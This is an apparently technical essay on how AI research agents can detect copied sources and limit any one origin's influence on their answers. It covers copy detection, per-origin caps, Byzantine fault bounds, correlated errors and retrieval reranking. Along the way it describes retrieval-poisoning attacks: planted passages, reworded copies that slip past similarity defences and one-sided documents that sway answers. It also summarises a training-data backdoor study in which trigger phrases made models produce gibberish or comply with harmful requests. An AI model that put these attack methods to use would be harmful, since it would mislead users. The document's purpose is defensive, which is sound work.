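*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) applies to databases a method teachers use to catch cheats in multiple-choice tests, which is to look for identical wrong answers. Two pupils who make the same mistakes have probably copied, because there are many ways to be wrong, whereas pupils who give the same right answer may simply both know it.

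In the same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work:

| | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 (all correct) | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
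| Source 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 4 (copied source 3) | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 5 (copied source 3) | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy because source 3 is in effect counted three times. Agreement alone doesn't show copying, since sources 1 and 2 independently agree on three of the five people. Unlike the copying sources, they agree only on correct answers.

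Suppose each source is wrong 20 per cent of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 per cent of its entries. Two independent sources are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A copier and its original are both right with probability 0.77, only 1.2 times as high, so a shared correct answer is very weak evidence of copying. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2² / 100 = 0.0004. A copier and its original do so with probability 0.16, which is 400 times as high. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five.

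Sources 1 and 2 share three true claims and disagree on two others, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. Sources 3 and 5 share three false claims and one true one, and disagree on one other, which multiplies the odds by about 15 million.

Much of that strength comes from assuming 100 equally likely wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about four. A shared popular misconception is also weak evidence of copying, because many people arrive at it separately. A shared misspelt surname or odd wrong date is much stronger evidence.

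Dong and colleagues tested the method on computer science book listings from 877 online bookstores and checked the resulting author lists against the covers of 100 books. Voting found the right authors for 71 per cent of these books, and voting with copy detection for 83 per cent. Their full method, which also accounted for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings, reached 89 per cent.

Three limits make this method harder to use in an agent. The first is that it needs many comparable answers from the same sources. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had at least ten books in common, and two web pages about the same fire may share only a few facts. The method suits sources that a developer sees repeatedly, such as product databases. Even there, as *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) points out, checking every shared item for every pair of sources soon becomes too slow.

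The method also depends on identifying wrong answers, which is what the agent is trying to do in the first place. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate who copied whom, use that to estimate the true answers, and repeat both steps until the answers stop changing. They warned in a later account, *Data Fusion* (2015), that a source with many copies can outvote the others in the first round unless the method allows for copying from the start. The method then treats that source's errors as true and loses the best evidence of copying.

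Finally, copiers can avoid detection by adding noise. In one simulation, 1,000 sources that copied all of a fabricator's entries could not overturn a single true value, but six sources could when each copied only half of the entries and filled in the rest at random.

In ordinary prose, an agent can still look for errors that suggest documents share a source. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool for checking scientific papers, describes one fabricated reference that appeared in 16 papers. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that such references spread when researchers paste them from AI tools, search engines index the papers, and other researchers cite them again.

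The 16 groups of researchers may not have copied one another, however, because a language model may have invented the same reference for several of them. A shared model can therefore be a common origin. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) assumes this of AI agents built on the same model, whose errors tend to coincide. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), a scheme for tracking where claims come from, counts one chain of reports as confirming another only if the two differ in who passed the claim on, which model family handled it, and which source it started from.

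### Asking a model to trace the evidence

A language model can use clues that similarity scores don't, such as a line attributing a figure to a company statement. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, ask a model to find each cited document's "evidence root", the original source of its support for the main claim. They instruct it to assign the same root to reposts, paraphrases and multiple channels of one organisation, but different roots to separate interviews, experiments or datasets, even when these concern the same event. A roundup of other outlets' reports shares the root of whatever it summarises.

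One study examined 256 real answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own correctness test. Eighty-five of them, a third, cited several pages that all went back to one original source. Counting websites would not have revealed the problem, because by that measure nearly every answer had independent support.

Their October 2026 benchmark contains 1,160 test cases. In each case, a model works through up to six questions about how an answer uses its sources, stopping at the first failure. The third question is about whether the sources are independent. The model scores a point only if its final verdict is right.

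| Model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% |

These scores are each model's best across the reasoning settings tested. The trained Qwen model is small enough to check every answer an agent gives, and it used less than a sixth as much text per verdict as GLM-5.3-Flash. On the independence question alone, it had an F1 score of 0.89, and a version twice its size scored 0.90. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

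Real searches are probably harder than these test cases. The researchers built the cases by rewriting answers and adding documents where necessary. Human experts threw out 332 cases where they disagreed with the AI judges, so the remaining ones are likely to be clearer than average. The material is mostly Chinese and comes from one service. The model also has only the documents to work from, so it cannot detect that two newspapers relied on the same anonymous official if neither mentions it.

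### An order of checks

No single check catches every kind of copy, so an agent needs several. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, and to stop checking a pair of documents once one check shows that the claim in question has the same origin in both.

1. Read the credits. An agency name, a phrase such as "according to the company" or a link to a press release often settles the matter at once.
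2. Delete repeated page text and compare the wording. Merge documents with a similarity of 0.6 or more, and set aside for closer inspection any pair with a long passage in common.
3. Compare names and figures in the remaining documents about the same event. Merge a later report with an earlier one if less than 40 per cent of its items are new.
4. Look up owners and publication times. A shared owner is a reason to check whether each newsroom did its own reporting. Times can rule out copying in one direction, and Kuntur and colleagues discarded more than half of their 8,432 initial matches because the Slovenian article had come first.
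5. Look for shared mistakes, especially unusual ones.
6. If the claim is important and the documents still look separate, ask a model to trace the evidence root of each.

An agent needs to be careful when it uses publication times to work out which source copied another. The earliest document it finds may itself be a copy of one it never retrieved. Berti-Equille and colleagues add that a slow but independent source can look like a copier.

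In the factory example, the first two checks would probably group the four agency stories. They might miss the trade site's rewrite, but the third check would show that nearly all the names and figures in the rewrite also appear in the press release.

### When the origin is unknown

All these checks look for signs of copying, but a copy can pass every one of them. The origin of many documents will remain unknown, so the agent needs a default way to treat them.

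When an agent needs independent confirmation, it is safer not to count a document of unknown origin as a second source unless the document shows some sign of separate work, such as a named witness, an original photograph or a record that the other source did not have. That default would be too strict for a cap on how much one source can contribute, because putting every unknown document into one group would exclude most of the web. For a cap, the agent can instead group documents by account on sites where anyone can post, and by site owner everywhere else.

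Wrongly merging independent reports seems to do less damage than failing to merge copies. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that shows a language model one report from each chain and asks it whether a claim is true. When the share of independent reports wrongly merged rose from 5 to 30 per cent, the model accepted 42 per cent of true claims, down from 49 per cent, and no more of the copied lies. When the system failed to merge copies, it showed the model the same lie several times.

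Wrongly merging sources can do more harm when those sources are accurate. In the experiments in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, discounting a group of agreeing agents improved accuracy when the group was weaker than the others and reduced it when the group was the strongest. Four newspapers that agree because each sent a reporter should outweigh one that disagrees, but an agent that wrongly merges the four counts only one report on each side.

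The agent should record why it counted documents as one source and which origins it could not establish. It can then tell the user, for example, that four newspapers blame arson, that all four took the claim from one agency, and that it does not know where the agency got it.

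## Setting the limit on any one source's share

After an agent groups its passages by origin, it needs to cap each origin's share. An origin is *captured* if an attacker controls it or has misled it, and the right cap depends on how many captured origins the agent has to withstand. The agent cannot tell which origins are captured, so the cap has to apply to all of them.

If each origin may supply at most a share c of the evidence, f captured origins can supply at most f × c of it. With a cap of 20 per cent, two captured origins can supply at most 40 per cent and three at most 60 per cent. If every honest passage gives the right answer, that answer has a majority whenever f × c is below one half.

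When an agent draws on ten passages, a 20 per cent cap allows each origin two. Two captured origins can then supply four passages, against six honest ones. That honest majority may not be enough, because attackers write their passages to answer the question, while many honest passages are only about the same subject. If the agent asks what started a factory fire, an article on the factory's history takes up one of the ten places without naming a cause. If only four honest passages name a cause, one captured origin is outvoted four to two, but two captured origins tie the vote at four each, so the cap withstands only one captured origin.

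The condition to check is therefore f × m < h, where m is the cap in passages and h is the number of honest passages that give the right answer. For an agent that reads ten passages:

| Cap per origin | Fewest origins that can fill ten places | Captured origins withstood if every honest passage answers | Captured origins withstood if only four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
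| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When only four honest passages answer the question, only a cap of one passage per origin protects against two captured origins. That cap requires ten separate origins, which many questions do not have. The developer could instead keep the cap at two and let the agent read twelve passages, of which four would be planted and eight honest. If two-thirds of the honest passages answer the question, about five would give the right answer, outnumbering the four planted ones.

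It also helps to discard the passages that do not answer the question before applying the cap. Suppose an agent looking for the cause of a problem reads ten passages, two of them from the same source. That source supplied 20 per cent of what the agent read, but if only six passages name a cause, including those two, it supplied a third of the evidence on the question.

Honest sources can also disagree. Suppose six honest passages split four to two because two are out of date. An attacker who controls four more passages does best by supporting the outdated answer, which then wins six to four, whereas a newly invented answer would only tie with the current one at four each.

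No formula gives f, so the developer has to estimate it from how much money and work an attacker would need to add another origin. Stoner's championship website cost about $12, so a cap that counts domains makes his kind of attack only slightly more expensive. Faking a second newsroom with its own reporters takes far more work.

The arithmetic also assumes that the system counts separate answers, for example by taking a vote. A model that reads all ten passages together may give two vivid ones more weight than six dull ones, so these figures describe the best case.

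### Two bounds from fault-tolerant computing

Engineers have worked out similar limits for unreliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all carry out the same plan even if some of the others are traitors. This is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so an army with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 generals.

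Three generals are too few to withstand one traitor, because a traitor can tell different people different things. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. The first receives an order to attack, and the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first cannot tell which. With a third lieutenant, all three can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority, so a single traitor can no longer split the loyal generals.

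An agent that counts answers on its own does not have to reach agreement with other agents, so it only needs more honest origins than captured ones. To withstand f captured origins, it needs f + 1 honest ones, or 2f + 1 in total. For two captured origins that means five, and a cap of two passages per origin guarantees at least five origins among ten passages. A developer who used 3f + 1 by mistake would require seven, and the agent would give up on questions it could have answered with five.

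An origin that gives no answer raises the number of origins the agent needs by less than a captured one does. With f captured origins and s silent ones, the agent needs 2f + s + 1 in total. Each captured origin counts twice because it replaces an honest origin and also votes against the remaining honest ones.

The larger bound matters when several agents pool their findings without a trusted coordinator. A captured agent might report different things to different colleagues, and a website can show each visitor a different page. If a trusted program fetches each page once and gives every agent the same copy, the website can't show them different versions. Signatures stop agents from misreporting what other agents said. Lamport and colleagues showed that when nobody can forge a written message, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

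In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", loyal lieutenants can agree on a bad order if a traitorous commander signs it and sends it to all of them. Similarly, a faulty radar can give every processor in a computer system the same false reading. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate input devices for important readings, as well as several processors. A source diversity rule applies the same advice to documents.

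"The Byzantine Generals Problem" argues that a few traitors can change the result of a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but when honest sources are split on a question of fact, one side may be wrong, and a few planted passages can give it the majority.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

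When the answer is a number, the agent can combine the figures instead of counting votes. Suppose five sources put the number of people injured in the fire at 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14. The mean is 12.4 and the median is 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the mean rises to 209.6 but the median is still 12. The median stays at 12 if the attacker also changes the 13 to 1,000. It becomes 1,000 only if the attacker captures a third source and changes its figure to 1,000 too.

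The *breakdown point* of a method is the share of bad values it can tolerate before the result can move arbitrarily far. For the mean it is zero, because one bad value can move the result that far however many good ones there are. For the median it is one half, the same as for a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues allow the median as a form of majority vote when the answers have a natural order. A trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, lies in between. Here it gives 12.3. Dropping one value in five from each end protects against one bad source but not against two that exaggerate in the same direction.

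Even with a high breakdown point, an attacker can still choose among honest values. If three honest sources estimate a crowd at 100, 200 and 300, two captured sources can make the median 300 by giving huge figures or 100 by giving tiny ones. The result stays within the honest range, but this gives little protection when the range is wide.

Engineers who train one model on many machines also limit each machine's influence. Each machine proposes changes to the model, and if the system averages these proposals, one faulty machine can steer the result. Some systems use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposed values for each number in the model and averages the rest. Krum, a rule from 2017, adopts the proposal that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. It relies on non-faulty machines making similar proposals, so it can reject a proposal from a non-faulty machine that has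 unusual data. Limits on a source's influence apply the same approach to documents and share this weakness, since a vote among sources can reject the only one that is right.

### When separate origins make the same mistakes

More origins help a lot if their failures are unrelated. Suppose each origin has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. With five origins supplying two passages each, the chance that captured origins supply most of the passages is about 0.9 per cent. With ten origins supplying one passage each, the chance that captured origins supply at least half is under 0.2 per cent. But if one misleading statement would fool every origin, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many the agent consults.

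The effective number of sources can take this into account. Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The average of their estimates has variance v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k. An average of n independent sources would have variance v / n. Setting these equal gives

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent sources. As more sources are added, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no number of such sources is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent ones.

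| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper limits "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.3, tightening the cap from two to one, which raises the number of origins from five to ten, adds the equivalent of less than half an independent source. Two independent sources give more information than any number of sources whose errors correlate at 0.5. After the first few origins, an agent therefore gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as a court record, than from more news reports.

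The formula is only approximate for most of what an agent reads. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that it is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations, and warns against relying on it elsewhere. For yes-or-no reports, it gives a value that is slightly too high. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports that are each right 65 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

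The correlation is harder to find than the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a rough range. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, made forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research. At a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent people.

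### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

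Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more. The experiment's published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

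Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs, so the students' shared teachers cannot explain all the coinciding failures. Some of the mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

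A recent replication supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected.

Voting still helped. The researchers tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Nearly all of this improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group only 419. But 95 per cent of the way down a ranking from best to worst, a single program failed 429 times and a group 419. Many programs had drawn the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing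 them, and voting cannot correct a misunderstanding that the programs share.

News sources can fail in the same way. A vote corrects one reporter's mistake, but if the fire service issues an ambiguous statement, five reporters who never spoke to one another may all misread it. Grouping documents by origin would not reveal the problem, because each reporter gathered the information separately.

Voting over AI-written programs seems to deliver somewhat under half of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of that gain, and under 30 per cent when one model had written the whole group. Changing the model mattered much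 more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Choosing only good models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Web sources can share errors too, because people increasingly use the same few models to write what agents read. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or novel situation as a possible warning sign. That seems sensible for agents that work on obscure questions, because agreement is easiest to fake there.

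### One document, many reports

An agent can also create correlated evidence itself. If it sends the same page to several reader agents and counts their summaries separately, it counts one source several times. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already collected. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one person pretends to be many.

His experiment used short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo contained figures from which a reader could work out a total that differed somewhat from the company's true revenue. A small language model read a memo up to 32 times, and a program combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time.

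With one report, the range contained the true figure in 94 per cent of cases. When the program treated 32 reports from the same memo as independent, the range contained it in only 26 per cent. The extra reports made the program much more certain but could not correct an error in the memo. Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from a single memo, the range contained the true figure 40 per cent of the time. When each report had its own memo, this rose to 93 per cent.

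The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, and its reading errors correlated at about 0.72. With the memo's own shared error included, the total correlation was about 0.81, so 32 reports carried only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. A program that accounted for both kinds of dependence produced ranges that contained the true figure 94 to 95 per cent of the time. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of invented document, so the exact figures will not apply to web research.

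Bara also proves that an agent cannot tell from the reports alone how much evidence they provide. Suppose two reports agree on a yes-or-no question that was evenly balanced beforehand, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, their answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the two are independent, the chance is 84.5 per cent. The two cases look identical to an agent that sees only the reports, so it needs to know where the reports came from to assign the right probability.

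A cap of one passage per origin can discard useful evidence. Two write-ups of the same fire investigation, for example, may each correct slips in the other. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring such extra reports. They gave models puzzles in which two sources sent three reports each, and told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count only each source's earliest report almost perfectly. When the reports were in fact independent, their probabilities were typically about 21 percentage points off as a result. The same instruction made the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when all three reports were certain to be copies.

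A cap of one suits agents whose sources mostly repeat themselves or whose questions attract attackers. A cap of two keeps more of the evidence but withstands fewer captured origins.

### Contested answers and uncontested additions

A cap on shares protects an answer when honest sources contradict the planted claim. If one planted passage blames a fire on arson and six honest ones blame faulty wiring, the six can outweigh it. An attacker can avoid this by planting a claim that no honest source has any reason to mention, as Zhang and colleagues did with their invented restaurant. Then h is zero, and f × m < h fails for any cap that lets the attacker in at all.

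Research on training data shows that a source with a small share can still have a large effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally until it saw the phrase and then produced gibberish.

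The team found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not. Because the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the poisoned share fell from 0.0035 per cent of the training data to 0.00016 per cent, yet the attack remained about as effective. In further tests, models learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, or to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

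A likely explanation is that ordinary text contains nothing about the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the link. The phrase resembles the invented restaurant in that respect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching attack. Learning from millions of documents differs from reading ten of them, so the experiment supports the point about shares only by analogy.

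A cap on one origin's share allows more passages from that origin as the agent reads more. A 20 per cent cap allows two passages out of ten, but 40 out of 200 in a long research session. Those 40 passages could introduce 40 separate fabrications that no other source contradicts. A developer should therefore limit the number of passages per origin as well as the share. The share limit has to be relaxed when the agent reads only a few passages, because 20 per cent of four passages is less than one.

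Even a strict limit on each source's share lets in at least one passage, and one may be enough for an attacker to add a claim. Keeping such claims out requires a minimum number of origins that support each claim. If an attacker controls at most f origins, any claim that f + 1 origins support has at least one supporter outside the attacker's control. To guard against one captured origin, an agent would have to find a restaurant in two places, neither copied from the other, before recommending it.

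## Applying the limit when documents are retrieved

A developer can apply the cap between the search and the model, before the agent has read anything. For an agent that reads ten passages, with a cap of two per origin, the procedure is:

1. Fetch more results than the agent needs, say 50, in order of relevance.
2. Group them by origin, using the checks for copies.
3. Take the top ten and remove all but the best two from each origin.
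4. Fill each empty place with the best remaining result from an origin that has no place yet.
5. If no new origins remain, take a second result from an origin that has only one place.
6. Stop when the next result falls below a minimum relevance, even if some places are still empty.

In the ten-passage example, A supplied five passages, B two, and C, D and E one each. The cap removes three of A's passages, and the outcome depends on what else the search found:

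| | Passages read | A's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 10 | 50% | 3.1 |
| Three refills from new origins | 10 | 20% | 7.1 |
| Three refills from C, D and E | 10 | 20% | 5 |
| One refill, from a new origin | 8 | 25% | 5.3 |
| No refills | 7 | 29% | 4.5 |

Without refills, the cap protects less than it seems to. An attacker who controls both A and B would supply four of the seven passages, a majority. With three refills from honest sources, they would supply four of ten. A developer who insists on limiting each source to 20 per cent could cut A and B to one passage each, but the agent would then read only five passages and lose two that may have been useful.

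The relevance floor stops the agent from filling the empty places with passages that do not address the question, which would lower A's share of the passages without reducing its influence on the answer. The floor should be a fixed standard, such as whether the passage addresses the question. If it were a fraction of the top result's score, an attacker could push legitimate results below it by writing one passage that matched the query very closely.

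The agent could also keep all five of A's passages and dilute them with other sources, but it would have to read 25 passages in total to bring A's share down to 20 per cent. Reading more passages can also introduce errors. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) tested questions whose answers are long lists. When the model read 50 passages instead of 25, it found more of the right items, but a noticeably larger share of the items it gave were wrong. *SMMBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, found a similar trade-off between covering more sources and admitting more noise.

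Applying the limit can be fast. *PCap* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a limit in live use on Facebook Marketplace, where the groups are product categories such as furniture or cars. A simple version added an average of 8.6 milliseconds to each request for more listings. Users viewed 0.31 per cent more listings, and the number they clicked on did not change significantly. Marketplace listings already have a category, but an agent has to work out each document's origin, which will usually take longer than applying the limit.

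Large search systems also split their index across many servers. If ten servers each return two from A, the combined list has twenty passages from A. Yuan and colleagues therefore apply the cap on each server and again when the system merges the results.

### Other ways to vary search results

The best-known way to avoid repetitive search results is *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It chooses documents one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

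λ × (similarity to the query) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to any document already chosen)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary ranking by relevance. Lower values put more weight on being different.

Suppose the agent is looking for the cause of a factory fire, has already chosen a news agency's story, and uses a λ of 0.5. A newspaper's copy of the story has a similarity of 0.85 to the query and 0.95 to the agency's story, so it scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.05. The fire service's statement is less similar to the query, at 0.70, but its similarity to the agency's story is only 0.40. It scores 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.15, so the agent chooses it next. With a λ of 0.9, the copy would score 0.67 and the statement 0.59, so the agent would choose the copy.

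MMR assumes that documents that look different cover different things. xQuAD, a method from Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, starts from the possible meanings of the query instead. Someone who types "java" may want the programming language, the coffee or the island. The method turns each reading into a sub-query qᵢ and scores a document d as

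(1 − λ) P(d|q) + λ Σᵢ P(qᵢ|q) P(d|qᵢ) Πⱼ (1 − P(dⱼ|qᵢ))

The first part is the document's relevance to the original query. The second adds up its relevance to each reading, weighted by the reading's importance and by the chance that none of the documents already chosen, dⱼ, satisfies that reading. If the list already has a page that satisfies the programming reading with probability 0.8, another programming page gets a fifth of the credit it would otherwise get for that reading, while a page about the island keeps all of its credit.

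On 50 test queries, xQuAD raised a standard ranking's score for relevant and varied results from 0.186 to 0.227, while MMR lowered it to 0.150. But xQuAD used the official list of meanings for each query. When it used suggestions from commercial search engines instead, it did no better than the standard ranking on the same measure.

Google's limit is closer to a source cap. Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* noted that, before June 2019, one domain could take four or five of the top ten results. Newcomb (2019) reported in *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here’s What to Expect* that users would now usually see no more than two listings from one site. The change was small in practice. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019), the search marketing company Moz checked 10,000 search terms and found that average site diversity rose from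 90.23 to 90.72 per cent.

According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, the limit generally counts subdomains as part of the main site, but Google still shows more than two listings from a site when it considers them especially relevant. The limit applies to each outlet separately, so it would not have stopped Stoner, whose two pages were on different sites.

### Why the cap should count origins

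Popular software for building retrieval systems offers MMR as a single setting, so a developer might use it as a source diversity rule. Doing so could help an attacker who makes the same claim in different words.

Suppose an attacker planted the first story in the fire example, along with a reworded version. The reworded version is as relevant as the newspaper's copy, at 0.85, but its similarity to the first story is only 0.50. It therefore scores 0.175, just enough to take the place of the fire service's statement. A cap of one passage per origin would exclude it regardless of its wording, provided the agent recognised that both passages had the same origin. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers already vary their wording to get past defences based on similarity.

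Methods based on similarity can also penalise honest agreement. MMR, for example, treats separate reports of the same event as repetition. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that groups retrieved documents by meaning and removes suspicious groups. The paper acknowledges that this defence may wrongly remove honest documents that closely agree, which are some of the most useful documents for an agent seeking confirmation.

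MMR can still help within a cap. If A has five passages and the cap is two, MMR can avoid choosing two that repeat each other.

The loss of relevance is another reason not to use MMR everywhere. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested MMR on questions that each need two Wikipedia articles. The system chose five passages from about 100 candidates, and a language model answered from them. With a λ of 0.5, MMR cut the share of needed articles that appeared among the five from 74.8 to 55.6 per cent, and exactly correct answers from 50.8 to 41.6 per cent. With a λ of 0.9, both losses were under one percentage point.

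Answering one question required the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and George V. Ordinary ranking found the 1925 article but filled the other four places with the honours lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR avoided this repetition but chose articles on Edward VII, George Champagne and two other people instead of the one on George V.

Adding near-copies to the candidates changed the results. When there were as many near-copies as original passages, MMR with a well-chosen λ found 22 percentage points more of the needed articles than ordinary ranking. MMR began to help when between 6 and 15 of the roughly 5,000 possible pairs of candidates were near-identical.

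Brouillette and colleagues therefore propose diversifying only when the top results contain fewer effectively distinct documents than the question needs. This rule captured 91 per cent of the gain from choosing the best method separately for each level of copying, and the check took about 20 microseconds. It is a sensible rule for saving space, but it would be a poor defence against capture because it never diversifies when a question needs only one piece of evidence. A single false page can most easily answer those questions.

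An origin cap can stay on for every question because it changes the results only when one origin exceeds it. It should therefore reduce relevance less than MMR does on ordinary searches. It could still reduce relevance a lot when most of the best passages come from one source. All the passages in this test came from Wikipedia, so a cap of two per website would have left the model with two passages instead of five.

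### Different origins and different opinions

On a controversial question, an attacker can mislead an agent without planting anything false. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 210 questions on 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They added model-written documents that used accurate facts to argue for one side. Two people checked 252 of these documents and found that the sources supported every verifiable claim.

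The system retrieved documents and passed five to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote a short answer. Another model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. Without added documents, the average score was +0.04. When added documents made up an average of 18.9 per cent of the documents that took a side on a topic, the average score was +0.37 if they argued in favour and −0.33 if against. Even a share of 6.4 per cent shifted the answers detectably in both directions.

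The defence sets a quota for each stance. A small classifier labels the top 20 results by stance, and the system takes the two best documents in favour, the two best against and the best neutral one. If it cannot fill a category, it searches down to the fiftieth result, then fills any remaining places by rank. The full version also tells the model that its documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

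| How the system chose five documents | Planted documents, attack in favour | Average score, attack in favour | Planted documents, attack against | Average score, attack against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five results | 1.74 | +0.37 | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | 1.27 | +0.33 | 1.15 | −0.23 |
| MMR (λ = 0.5) | 1.05 | +0.20 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Quota | 1.18 | +0.15 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
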